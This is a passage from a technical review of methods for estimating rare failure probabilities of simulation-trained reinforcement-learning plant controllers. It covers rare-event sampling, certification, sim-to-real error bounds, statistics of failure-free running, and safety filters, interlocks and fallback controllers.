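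Six levels with a probability of 0.1 each give a failure probability of $10^{-6}$. If the runs at each level were independent, estimating it with a 10% error would take about 30,000 runs in total instead of 100 million. The real number is higher because each run is a slightly altered copy of another, a drawback that *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) notes. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) recommends conditional probabilities between 0.1 and 0.3, because lower values make each level a rare-event problem and higher values require too many levels.

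Subset simulation can miss failures if its score is misleading. Suppose the score is the highest temperature so far, and cold feed lowers the temperature until the delayed reaction starts. The first level will then usually keep only hot-feed runs. Small changes cannot turn these into cold-feed runs without passing through normal temperatures, and runs at those temperatures are rejected because they score below the threshold. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adds importance sampling to handle several failure regions.

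*Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces subset simulation to an older technique called splitting. On a plant simulator, splitting would save the full state whenever a run reached, say, 90 °C, and start several new runs from there with fresh disturbances. According to the paper, ordinary subset simulation is not applicable when each run takes a lot of computation. This would be a problem for a detailed digital twin that had to be run 30,000 times.

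In **adaptive stress testing**, a second RL agent acts as the environment and chooses the disturbances. The method in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) requires only that the simulator can reset, advance one step, and report whether the run has failed or reached its time limit. The agent searches for the most probable failing run. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without failure. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes an optional term that reduces the penalty for a near miss.

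Suppose a policy fails when ten independent standard normal disturbances add up to 10 or more. A single disturbance of 10 reduces the logarithm of the run's probability by 50, while ten disturbances of 1 reduce it by only 5, so the agent learns to apply a steady, modest push. An engineer can then ask what would push the real plant that way. Many slightly different runs also fail, so finding this one does not give the failure probability, which is about 0.0008 in this example.

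*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification methods, including this one, for tending to converge on a single failure, so repairing it may leave others in place. The search can also need a great many runs. To reduce that number, *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) looks for failures in a crude simulator first, then adapts them to the detailed one. This method has no starting point for failures that exist only in the detailed simulator.

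In adversarial search, designers look for any permitted disturbance that causes a failure, regardless of its probability. They specify the permitted range, choose a score, and let an optimiser adjust the disturbances to worsen the score until the policy fails or the computing budget runs out. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists optimisers used for this, including genetic algorithms, tree search, deep RL and fast surrogate models.

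If the permitted range is too wide, the optimiser may return an absurd scenario, such as every sensor failing in the same second. If it finds no failures, the policy may be safe or the optimiser may have been poor. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) gives an example of a poor optimiser. Feng, Sun and colleagues rewarded simulated cars for making a self-driving car crash, but ordinary deep RL made no progress because almost none of its training steps had any bearing on a crash. The same algorithm learned to cause crashes when they trained it only on the critical moments, discarding 99.3% of the steps.

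### Measured speed-ups

Feng and colleagues also used this training on critical moments to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling. In their simulated traffic, most cars drove as people do in recorded data. At selected moments, a neural network set the probability that the most threatening car would make a dangerous manoeuvre. The other cars kept their natural behaviour, so they added no noise to the importance weights.

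On a two-lane road, plain sampling needed 190 million drives of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. With the trained traffic, 91,000 drives were enough, a reduction of about 2,100 times. Across seven road layouts and distances, the reduction ranged from about 940 to 2,300 times. Tests of a real car among simulated vehicles reached the same precision after 156 runs on one test track and 117 on another. Plain testing would have needed more than 20 million on either track.

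The trained traffic greatly reduces the number of drives needed, but its accuracy has been checked only loosely. Plain sampling produced only about 37 crashes in 234 million drives, so its estimated crash rate of $1.58\times10^{-7}$ is precise only to within about a third. The trained traffic produced around 10,000 crashes, and its estimate agreed with the one from plain sampling. The published counts also exclude the computation used to train the traffic, although the team reused it on a second driving model without retraining. When the network learned from drives generated by its own latest version, it underestimated the crash rate, as a proposal that misses a failure region would.

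Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, also report needing orders of magnitude fewer samples than their baselines. Plants are harder in one respect, because a plant may have no record of two pumps failing together, whereas Feng and colleagues could estimate natural behaviour from large sets of recorded driving. An error in the assumed distribution carries over to the estimate, however efficient the sampling. The reported saving in samples is also much smaller in industrial control, where DEPLOY-RL, described at the end of this section, used 152 simulated runs per policy and its closest competitor used 185.

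### Training on rare events

A policy also has to encounter rare events during training to learn how to handle them. Designers can make the events more frequent in simulation, but the policy will then learn to act as if they were equally frequent in the real plant. Suppose running a plant hard gains 1 extra unit per run but loses 100 if a pump fails, which happens in one run in 1,000. The true average gain is 0.9 per run, but if pumps fail in half the training runs, running hard appears to lose an average of 49.

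Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, correct this with importance weights. If the event has true probability $\varepsilon$ and the simulator produces it with probability $\hat\varepsilon$, each step has the weight

$$w = \begin{cases}\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon & \text{if the event occurs}\\ (1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

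In the pump example the weights are 0.002 and 1.998, and the average gain returns to 0.9. The algorithm also adjusts $\hat\varepsilon$ as it runs, to sample the event in proportion to the event's contribution to the policy's value.

Frank and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated telecommunications network linking ten cities, where one broken link could cut off part of the traffic. They give the natural probability of at least one break as about 0.9% a day, although their stated failure rate for each link implies 0.6%. The algorithm raised this probability to 15.5%. Its estimate of the policy's value settled quickly, while ordinary learning produced noisy estimates that took much longer to reach the same figure.

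The method only estimates the value of a fixed policy. It also requires engineers to know $\varepsilon$ and assumes that the controller's actions do not affect whether the event occurs. This assumption holds for a power cut but not for a runaway caused by closing the cooling valve. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) extended the idea to training with OFFER, an algorithm that learns which environmental conditions to oversample. It corrects the updates so that the policy still improves for the true conditions. *FIRE* (2022) applies Frank and colleagues' weights to Q-learning for moving computing tasks between servers that may fail.

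Corrected weights do not change the objective, so in the pump example a perfectly trained policy still runs the plant hard. A tail-risk objective such as EPOpt's gives failures more weight, but if the tail is the worst 5% of runs, an event with a probability of $10^{-6}$ still accounts for only one in 50,000 of those runs. The tail has to be about as rare as the event, and training then needs oversampling to produce enough runs in it.

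Another option is to train against limits stricter than the real ones. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) did this for a simulated batch reactor that had to stay below 420 K and 800 litres. The stricter limits reduced the amount of product by about 22% and the probability of breaking a real limit from 0.44 to 0.09, which is still far from rare.

For reactors, physical calculations can give warning long before an accident. In *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering*, Kummer presents work with Fricz and colleagues, published in 2026, on RL agents that use runaway criteria. These criteria test whether a reactor is losing thermal stability, for example by calculating whether small temperature differences will grow or die away. They could be used to penalise the agent much sooner after the action that caused the problem. In reactor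 B, a penalty at 12.5 °C, just past the point of no return, would arrive about 38 minutes before one at 30 °C.

Kummer also asks how large the penalty should be. If a faster batch earns an extra €1,000 but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a runaway, the penalty must exceed €100 million for the slower batch to have the higher expected reward. With plain sampling, that penalty would appear about once in 100,000 fast batches and overwhelm everything else the agent had learned. The talk lists tests on a laboratory pilot plant as future work.

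### DEPLOY-RL

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether to let a trained policy run a plant. The method approves the policy, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a PID controller or MPC runs the plant instead.

Engineers first write a deployment contract. It specifies a distribution of stresses, such as sensor noise, delay and drift, with 70% normal conditions and 30% stressed ones. It also sets the largest acceptable probability of failure, which is 5% in the experiments. Each simulated run $x$ receives a score

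$$f(x) = 1 - \big(0.5\,v + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,t\big)$$

where $v$ is the rate at which the policy breaks the limits, $c$ measures how bad its worst 5% of outcomes are, and $t$ is the recovery time as a share of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. The violation rate would have to exceed 40% to cause a failure by itself, so this is a measure of overall performance more than of dangerous events.

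The method then has three stages:

1. A statistical model predicts the score across the range of stresses. The algorithm chooses each new run where the predicted score is close to 0.8, the prediction is uncertain and the contract makes the stress likely.
2. A neural network, the certifier, uses a summary of those runs to predict a risk $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. It learns from 200 other policies.
3. The certifier is checked on a further 500 policies, labelled unsafe if they fail in more than 5% of fresh runs drawn from the contract. From its errors the algorithm calculates a margin $q$, and approves the new policy only if $\hat p + q \le 0.05$.

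This last step is a form of conformal prediction, which uses a model's past errors to give a guarantee about its next prediction. Here it guarantees that the probability of a policy being both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. The guarantee applies only to the stress distribution in the contract, and only if the new policy is comparable to the 500 used for checking. A company that submitted the best-looking of many policies would break the second condition.

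Jang and colleagues tested the method on the Tennessee Eastman process and on a proprietary digital twin of a papermaking machine with 18 sensors and three actuators. The sheet's weight per square metre had to stay within 2% of its target and its moisture within 1.5%. They compared the twin's distributions, autocorrelation and step responses with held-out production data, but reported no error figures.

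| | Approved policies that were unsafe | Policies given a definite decision |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOY-RL, papermaking | 3.7% | 89.8% |
| DEPLOY-RL, Tennessee Eastman | 5.1% | 87.2% |
| DEPLOY-RL, average | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Best baseline in the main comparison, average | 8.6% | 79.8% |

DEPLOY-RL's advantage is smaller against a standard boundary-search method, which appears only in a second comparison. When every method was adjusted to decide on 85% of policies, DEPLOY-RL wrongly approved 4.8% and the boundary-search method 7.2%. Without the option to abstain, DEPLOY-RL's rate rose to 16.4%. It rose to 19.4% when the stresses differed from the contract by 30%, or to 9.2% if the team kept recalibrating.

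The 10% guarantee limits wrongly approved policies as a share of all policies, whereas the 4.4% result is their share of approved policies. If the method approved half of all policies, up to a fifth of the approved ones could be unsafe and the guarantee would still hold.

The permitted failure probability is also far higher than a plant could accept for a serious accident. A papermaking run lasts eight hours, so under the contract's conditions a policy at the 5% limit would fail about once a week. Failures that common do not need a special search, since 500 plain runs of one policy would measure a 5% failure probability with a standard error of about one percentage point. DEPLOY-RL needs only 152 runs for each new policy, but preparing the certifier takes 250,000 runs if each of the 500 checking policies requires 500. That preparation can be worthwhile only when engineers have many similar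 policies to assess or each run is slow.

All the tests took place in simulation. Jang and colleagues describe the method as a gate, not a solution to the reality gap. Before an approved policy controls a plant, they recommend checking the twin's accuracy and running the policy in shadow mode, where it calculates actions without applying them.

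## What a simulated failure rate says about the real plant

If a policy fails in ten of a million simulated runs, its estimated failure probability is $10^{-5}$ per run. That figure describes the simulator. Three differences separate it from the failure probability on the real plant:

$$p_{real} = \hat p + \underbrace{(p_{sim}-\hat p)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(p_{in}-p_{sim})}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{p_{out}}_{\text{outside events}}$$

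Here $\hat p$ is the estimate from a finite number of runs, and $p_{sim}$ is the simulator's exact failure probability. $p_{out}$ is the probability that a real run fails because of an event the simulator cannot produce, and $p_{in}$ is the probability that it fails for any other reason. $p_{in}$ differs from $p_{sim}$ when the simulator's equations are inexact or when engineers assumed the wrong distribution of disturbances. The residual risk is the part of $p_{real}$ due to failures that the plant's safeguards don't catch.

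More simulation reduces only the sampling error. With ten failures in a million runs, the standard error is about $3\times10^{-6}$, and 100 million runs would cut it to $3\times10^{-7}$. Importance sampling reaches that precision with fewer runs, but it still estimates $p_{sim}$. Suppose a technician has left a valve shut in one real run in 10,000, the simulator does not include this fault, and the policy fails in half of those runs. Then $p_{out}$ is $5\times10^{-5}$, five times the simulated failure rate, and no number of simulated runs would reveal it.

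### How much a small model error can matter

Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulator's distribution of next states lies within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the plant's. Start a real run and a simulated run from the same state under the same policy. A standard property of total variation lets us pair the random draws so that the two next states are identical with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The runs then stay identical for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. One run can fail without the other only if they have separated, so

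$$|p_{real}-p_{sim}| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H \le H\varepsilon$$

This is the same accumulation of errors as in the simulation lemma, applied to failures instead of rewards. It covers outside events only if $\varepsilon$ includes them, and an $\varepsilon$ estimated from ordinary operating data will not include them.

The papermaking runs of Jang and colleagues have 480 one-minute steps. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the real and simulated failure probabilities could differ by up to 4.8 percentage points, which is 4,800 times a target of $10^{-5}$. Reducing the bound to that target would require an $\varepsilon$ of about $2\times10^{-8}$. To show with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is that small, engineers would have to watch the plant for about 270 years without seeing a wrongly predicted step, even if they could recognise every such step.

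The bound describes the worst case, in which every wrong step leads to a failure. If the simulator omitted a valve jam that occurs once in 10,000 minutes and always causes a failure, the gap would be almost as large as the bound. Most model errors do less harm. If the plant, after any wrong step, still has at most a probability $q$ of failing later in the run, the bound falls to $H\varepsilon q$. With $q = 0.001$ the gap is at most $4.8\times10^{-5}$, which is much smaller but still misses the target. Engineers also have to justify the value of $q$, which is hardest for the states they know least about.

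Measuring the error in physical units can help more. In reactor A from the earlier example, model errors of up to 0.1 °C a minute never add up to more than 1 °C. Engineers can therefore count every simulated run that comes within 1 °C of the limit as a failure. The resulting failure rate is an upper bound on $p_{in}$, apart from sampling error, if the disturbances are modelled correctly. This does not work for reactor B, where such errors can keep growing.

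Model error also varies from state to state, so a single worst-case figure can be needlessly pessimistic. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, fit a neural network to the gap between simulator and reality over the whole state space, with a formal guarantee that extends to states where they have no data. They tested it on a wheeled robot and a pendulum, but used a high-fidelity simulator in place of reality, so the measured gap leaves out anything that simulator omits.

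### Errors in the assumed disturbances

A perfect model of the plant can still give the wrong failure rate if the simulated disturbances have the wrong distribution. In the earlier importance-sampling example, the policy failed when the feed temperature rose more than five standard deviations above normal, which had a probability of $2.9\times10^{-7}$. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than engineers assumed, that threshold is only 4.55 true standard deviations above normal, and the failure probability is $2.7\times10^{-6}$, nearly ten times higher. The 570 weighted runs would still give a standard error of about 10%.

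With about 200 independent readings, a 10% error in the spread would be two standard errors, which is enough to notice. Feed temperatures taken a few minutes apart are not independent, so collecting 200 independent ones may take months.

The shape of the distribution matters even more. Student's $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom looks much like a normal curve in the middle but has heavier tails. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it exceeds five standard deviations with a probability of about $6.6\times10^{-4}$, more than 2,000 times the probability under a normal distribution. A few dozen readings are often too few to tell the two curves apart. Engineers can sometimes settle the question with a physical limit, such as the fact that the supply cannot get hotter than the boiler that heats it.

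Jang and colleagues call their approval method's guarantees "simulator-relative" for a similar reason. When the stresses differed from the assumed ones by only 10%, the share of approved policies that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2%.

### What failure-free running can show

Running the policy on the plant avoids model error, because the plant produces its own disturbances and faults. If failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

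$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Four years without a failure, or about 35,000 hours, give an upper bound of about $9\times10^{-5}$ per hour, or roughly one failure every 16 months.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions that operate continuously into bands by their rate of dangerous failures. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that in this mode the probability of a dangerous failure per hour is equivalent to the hazard rate, because nothing else has to go wrong first. The table shows how long a function would have to run without failure to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is within the upper limit of each band.

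| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 34 years |
| 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 340 years |
| 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 34,000 years |

A four-year record is not enough to show that the policy meets even the weakest level. Its true failure rate could still be far below the bound, so the policy is not necessarily dangerous. An ordinary plant controller does not have to meet these levels if separate protective systems do, but the record could not justify removing those systems.

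Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the general argument about software for which designers claim extremely low failure rates. Someone who begins with no opinion about $\lambda$, and treats all values as equally plausible, should have beliefs proportional to $e^{-\lambda t}$ after $t$ failure-free hours. The probability of another $t$ hours without failure is then

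$$\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{2}$$

Four years without a failure therefore justify only a 50% chance that the next four will be the same, unless there is other evidence, such as a proof about the controller or long experience with similar designs. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

The rule of three also gives optimistic bounds when applied to real records. It requires the policy and the plant to stay the same, but the ENEOS column's four years may cover several versions of the policy. It also requires engineers to count every failure, including those that an operator or an interlock stopped, and future hours to resemble the recorded ones. If a policy is most likely to fail during start-up and the plant starts twice a year, four years provide eight relevant trials. Eight successes are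 compatible with a failure probability of up to 31% per start-up.

Pooling the records of several plants helps if they run the same policy under similar conditions. Ten such columns would accumulate 350,000 hours in four years, just enough for the weakest level. A single failure would raise the required time to about 474,000 hours.

### Putting a measured gap into the simulator

Neither source is enough alone, so researchers have looked for ways to combine many simulated tests with a few real ones. Most of the evidence so far comes from work on robots.

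Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the simulator's error and added it to the simulation. They sent small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a test facility at Georgia Tech, to random positions and gave them random commands. After each command, they compared the robot's movement with the prediction of a very simple model. The largest error in 600 comparisons became their bound. If more than 0.5% of all errors exceeded that bound, 600 random comparisons would have less than a 5% chance of all falling within it. This is the rule of three again, applied to comparisons instead of hours. For a four-legged robot, 100 comparisons gave a bound that covers 97% of errors.

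The team then added random disturbances of up to this size to every simulated step and looked for controllers that succeeded in at least 99% of simulated runs, with 95% confidence. The chosen controllers reached their goals without a collision in all 40 hardware runs on the wheeled robots and all ten on the four-legged one. Those hardware runs alone are compatible with failure rates of up to 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged one.

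The bound covers only one step, while a run can last 200 steps. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound, 63% of 200-step runs would exceed it at least once. To keep the chance of exceeding it anywhere in such a run below $10^{-5}$, the team would have needed about 60 million comparisons. The added disturbances also point in random directions and partly cancel out, whereas a real model error may push the same way at every step.

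### Correcting the simulated average

Newer methods leave the simulator alone and correct its average result. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. Its basic estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(y_i-g_i)$$

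where the $g$ are simulated scores and the $y$ are real ones. The average over $N$ simulations may be biased. To correct it, the team runs $n$ paired tests, each with the same object and starting position in reality and in simulation, and adds the average difference. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, provided that the paired tests and the extra simulations come from the same distribution.

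Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated scores by a weight that minimises the variance of the estimate. With the best weight, the variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated scores in the paired tests. Unlimited simulation can therefore remove at most a fraction $\rho^2$ of the variance. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of it.

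| Test | Paired tests | Extra simulations | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, policy trained on one object (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 700 | 0.72 | Confidence interval 14% narrower |
| Robot arm, general-purpose policy (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | About 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real tests for the same interval |
| Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle (Luo, Yang and colleagues) | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 real tests |
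| Four-legged robot, speed error (Luo, Yang and colleagues) | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | Variance 0.3% lower |

The driving result is impressive, but it depends on a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives almost perfectly. For the general-purpose arm policy, leaving out the hardest starting position reduced the correlation to about −0.05, and the simulations then gave no benefit. With that position included, the team ran up to 50,000 simulations, but adding more stopped helping after about 5,000 because the spread of the paired differences limits how narrow the interval can get. The arm experiments also only loosely meet the requirement of a common distribution, since the extra simulated objects came from a separate library that the team filtered to resemble its 120 real objects.

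The four-legged robot most closely resembles a simulation-trained plant controller, because its policy was trained by RL in simulation. The simulator hardly predicted which commands the real robot would follow badly. The team then used 40 of the pairs to learn a better prediction of the real error, which cut the variance by 6%. *Sim2Val* equates this with 38% more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so about 13 more tests would have had the same effect.

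Operators could create paired tests by replaying a recorded day's weather, feedstock and demand in the plant's digital twin. The real and simulated results may correlate weakly even if the twin is accurate on average. Aljalbout and colleagues note that chaotic processes such as turbulence cannot be reproduced run by run, even with a perfect model.

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, remove the need for pairs. Their method tests every candidate value $\mu$ of the average score by betting against it. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each real result $y_t$, chooses a stake $\lambda_t$. The wealth then changes by the factor

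$$1+\lambda_t\,(y_t-\mu)$$

If $\mu$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method therefore rejects any $\mu$ for which the wealth reaches 20. It uses a collection of simulators to help set the stakes, giving more weight to those that predict the real results well. Poor simulators make the bets less profitable and the interval wider, but the 95% guarantee still holds.

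Across artificial data and tests of three robots, the resulting intervals were on average 52% narrower than those from the methods Chen and Weng used for comparison. The reduction was 32% with 30 or fewer real tests, and 10% with ten or fewer. Some of the "simulators" were artificial distributions with no connection to the robot, so part of the gain does not require a digital twin.

### Why rare failures remain out of reach

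All these methods work best when the real tests include some failures. If a policy fails in 20% of runs, 60 real tests will contain about 12 failures, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 5.2 percentage points. Unlimited simulation with a correlation of 0.72 would reduce it to 3.6 points, a worthwhile improvement.

If the policy fails once in 100,000 runs, the 60 tests will almost certainly contain no failures. If the simulator also predicts success every time, every paired difference is zero, and so is the correction. But 60 agreements are compatible with a 5% chance that the plant fails where the simulator predicts success, which is 5,000 times the failure rate in question.

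The betting method has the same limit. After a successful test, scored as 0, the largest permitted bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by $1/(1-\mu)$. After $n$ successes the wealth can reach 20 only if $(1-\mu)^n \le 0.05$, which requires $\mu$ to be at least about $3/n$. Even a perfect simulator therefore cannot bring the upper limit on the failure rate below the $3/n$ given by the rule of three. Going below this requires assumptions that link rare behaviour to common behaviour. Luo, Yang and colleagues say that measuring the tails is critical to validation but outside the scope of their method.

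One such assumption is that accidents develop through milder events that the plant does experience. Suppose a reactor's temperature crosses an alarm limit 20 times in four years under the policy's control. The measured rate is $5.7\times10^{-4}$ per hour, with a standard error of about 22%. If one in 1,000 simulated crossings turns into a runaway, the estimated runaway rate is $5.7\times10^{-7}$ per hour. This estimate relies on the simulator only for what happens after the alarm, and engineers can compare that simulated behaviour with 20 real recoveries. However, 20 recoveries are too few to confirm the figure of one in 1,000, and the estimate leaves out any runaway that never triggers the alarm, such as one that occurs while the thermometer is stuck at 80 °C.

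## Safeguards around a simulation-trained controller

Engineers can tolerate occasional failures of a learned controller if separate equipment stops the plant in time. An accident then requires two things to go wrong. The controller has to drive the plant to a dangerous limit, which engineers call a demand, and the protection has to fail to respond. The accident rate is

$$\text{accidents per year} = D \times \Pr(\text{protection fails}\mid\text{demand})$$

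where $D$ is the number of demands per year and the second factor is the probability of failure on demand.

Suppose an interlock shuts a reactor down when it overheats. The interlock develops hidden faults at a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour, which technicians find and repair in a yearly test. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the interlock is out of action about $10^{-6}\times 8{,}760/2 = 0.44\%$ of the time. If the policy causes the reactor to overheat once every two years, the accident rate is $0.5\times0.0044 = 0.0022$ a year, or about one in 460 years.

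The interlock also makes the evidence easier to collect. By the rule of three, showing that an unprotected controller causes fewer than one accident in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years of operation without an accident. With the interlock, the controller only has to create fewer than 0.23 demands a year. Showing that would take 13 years without a demand, and ten identical plants could accumulate those 13 years in 16 months.

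The multiplication works only while demands are rarer than tests. If the policy created a demand every month, almost every interlock fault would lead to an accident before the next yearly test. The accident rate would then approach the interlock's fault rate, about once in 114 years. A policy that saves energy by running closer to a limit can lose much of the interlock's protection in this way.

### Shared causes

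The calculation also assumes that whatever creates the demand does not disable the protection. Suppose the policy and the interlock read the same thermometer, which sticks at a normal reading once in 50 years. If the temperature then rises, the policy will not cool the reactor and the interlock will not stop it. If the reactor overheats in half of these cases, they add 0.01 accidents a year. This makes the total more than five times the original figure, and a better shutdown valve would not reduce the added risk.

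A digital twin can also be a shared cause of failure. Engineers who trust Model A might use it both to train the policy and to design an interlock that opens the cooling valve fully at 15 °C above the setpoint. Reactor B cannot recover from that temperature, so on the real plant the interlock would fail on every demand. If operators also bypass the interlock during start-up, and the policy creates most of the demands on it then, the yearly average of 0.44% is far too low.

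### Filtering commands before they reach the plant

A run-time safety filter checks each command and changes those that would break a limit, so it intervenes earlier than an interlock, which usually stops production. Most filters rely on the same sensors as the policy, and often on the same model, so engineers should not multiply the failure probabilities of the filter and the policy as if they were independent.

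| Method | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action limits | Minimum and maximum commands | Permits a command that is wrong for the present state |
| Projection onto a safe set | Current state, list of safe actions or a model to find them | Accepts a safe next step that leads to a dead end |
| Control barrier function | Current state, model, formula for distance from danger | No permitted command satisfies it, or the model is wrong |
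| Predictive safety filter | Current state, model, safe region where each plan must end | Finds no plan, or finds one that fails on the real plant |
| Simplex architecture | Current state, fallback controller, region from which it can recover | Switches too late |

A filter with fixed limits needs no model and replaces the policy's command $u$ with $\min(\max(u, u_{min}), u_{max})$. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a house's controllers could not choose a heating setpoint below 17 °C. That limit holds whatever the policy does, but it applies to the setpoint, not the temperature, so the house would still get cold if the heater broke down. Fixed limits also don't change with the plant's state. In reactor B, opening the cooling valve by 5 points is a normal command, but it is too little at a deviation of 10 °C. Restricting agents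 to an operating recipe, as Brandner and Lucia did, is a more flexible version of the same idea.

**Projection** replaces an unsafe action $a$ with the nearest safe one:

$$a_{safe} = \arg\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{safe}} \lVert a'-a\rVert_2$$

If $\mathcal{A}_{safe}$ contains only actuator limits, this needs no model either. Su and colleagues note that limiting actions is straightforward in power systems, while keeping the next state safe is hard because the dynamics are nonlinear. They list projection among the methods that can enforce hard limits in theory, but warn that differences between the simulator and the real system may break the guarantee.

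Checking only one step ahead may also not be enough. Suppose a filter for reactor B accepts any command that keeps the next deviation below 15 °C. At a deviation of 12.5 °C, the policy proposes no extra cooling. The filter predicts 13.75 °C and accepts the command, although the reactor is already past its recovery limit of 12 °C.

**Control barrier functions** slow the approach to the limit. The designer chooses a function $b(x)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For a plant that follows $\dot x = f(x)+G(x)u$, the filter finds the command closest to the policy's that satisfies

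$$\nabla b(x)^\top\big(f(x)+G(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, b(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which $b$ changes, and $\alpha$ sets how fast $b$ may fall. $b$ is small near the boundary, so the plant may approach the boundary only slowly.

Suppose the deviation limit in reactor B is 10 °C and the filter lets the remaining distance to it shrink by at most 20% a minute. At 9 °C, the deviation a minute later may be no more than 9.2 °C, so the filter opens the valve by at least 5.8 points even if the policy commands no extra opening. A filter built on Model A would allow a command for no extra cooling at any deviation up to 20 °C. The real reactor's deviation would then rise from 9 °C to more than 12 °C in four minutes without the filter changing any command.

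*Physical AI* (2026) notes that the filter's safety condition may become impossible to satisfy near a boundary, and that the filter also needs up-to-date state estimates and a fallback for when its optimisation fails. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) reduce the problem of unsatisfiable conditions for industrial systems by building the barrier from a set of states within which permitted commands can always keep the plant. One parameter sets how strongly the filter intervenes. Their guarantee assumes a known bound on the disturbances and does not cover the faster version of the filter, which uses a learned approximation.

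A **predictive safety filter** works like MPC. At every step, it looks for a sequence of commands $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ that solves

$$\min \lVert u_0-u_{policy}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in\mathcal{X}_i,\;\; x_N\in\mathcal{X}_{safe}$$

The filter applies the first planned input, $u_0$, and keeps the rest as a backup plan. If it finds no solution at the next step, it follows the backup. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) makes the limits $\mathcal{X}_i$ tighter than the real ones to allow for an assumed bound on the model's error.

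Longer plans leave the policy more freedom. Suppose every plan for reactor B must end within 2 °C of the setpoint, where the ordinary controller works without reaching the valve's limit. With ten one-minute steps, a plan exists only if the current deviation is below 8.1 °C, and with 25 steps it can be up to 11.1 °C. If the model may be wrong by 0.1 °C a minute, the ten-step figure falls to 7.5 °C. A large disturbance can still push the plant to a state from which no plan exists. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a way to guide the plant back by temporarily relaxing the limits, but this does not help if exceeding a limit causes irreversible damage, such as a burst vessel.

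*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes a model-based filter that approved an unsafe input. An RL agent schedules the power of a simulated salt-cooled nuclear reactor, and a reference governor, which adjusts setpoints instead of actuator commands, checks the schedule in a fast surrogate model. One limit keeps a heat exchanger's outlet temperature below 890 K. The governor predicted that a requested schedule would exceed this limit and changed it. However, the surrogate slightly underpredicted the temperature while the power was changing, and the adjusted schedule still broke the limit in the more detailed simulator that stood in for the plant.

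### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture passes the policy's commands through unchanged until a monitor detects that the plant is close to an unsafe state, then switches to a simpler, verified controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft system that uses a preset roll and pull-up to avoid hitting the ground.

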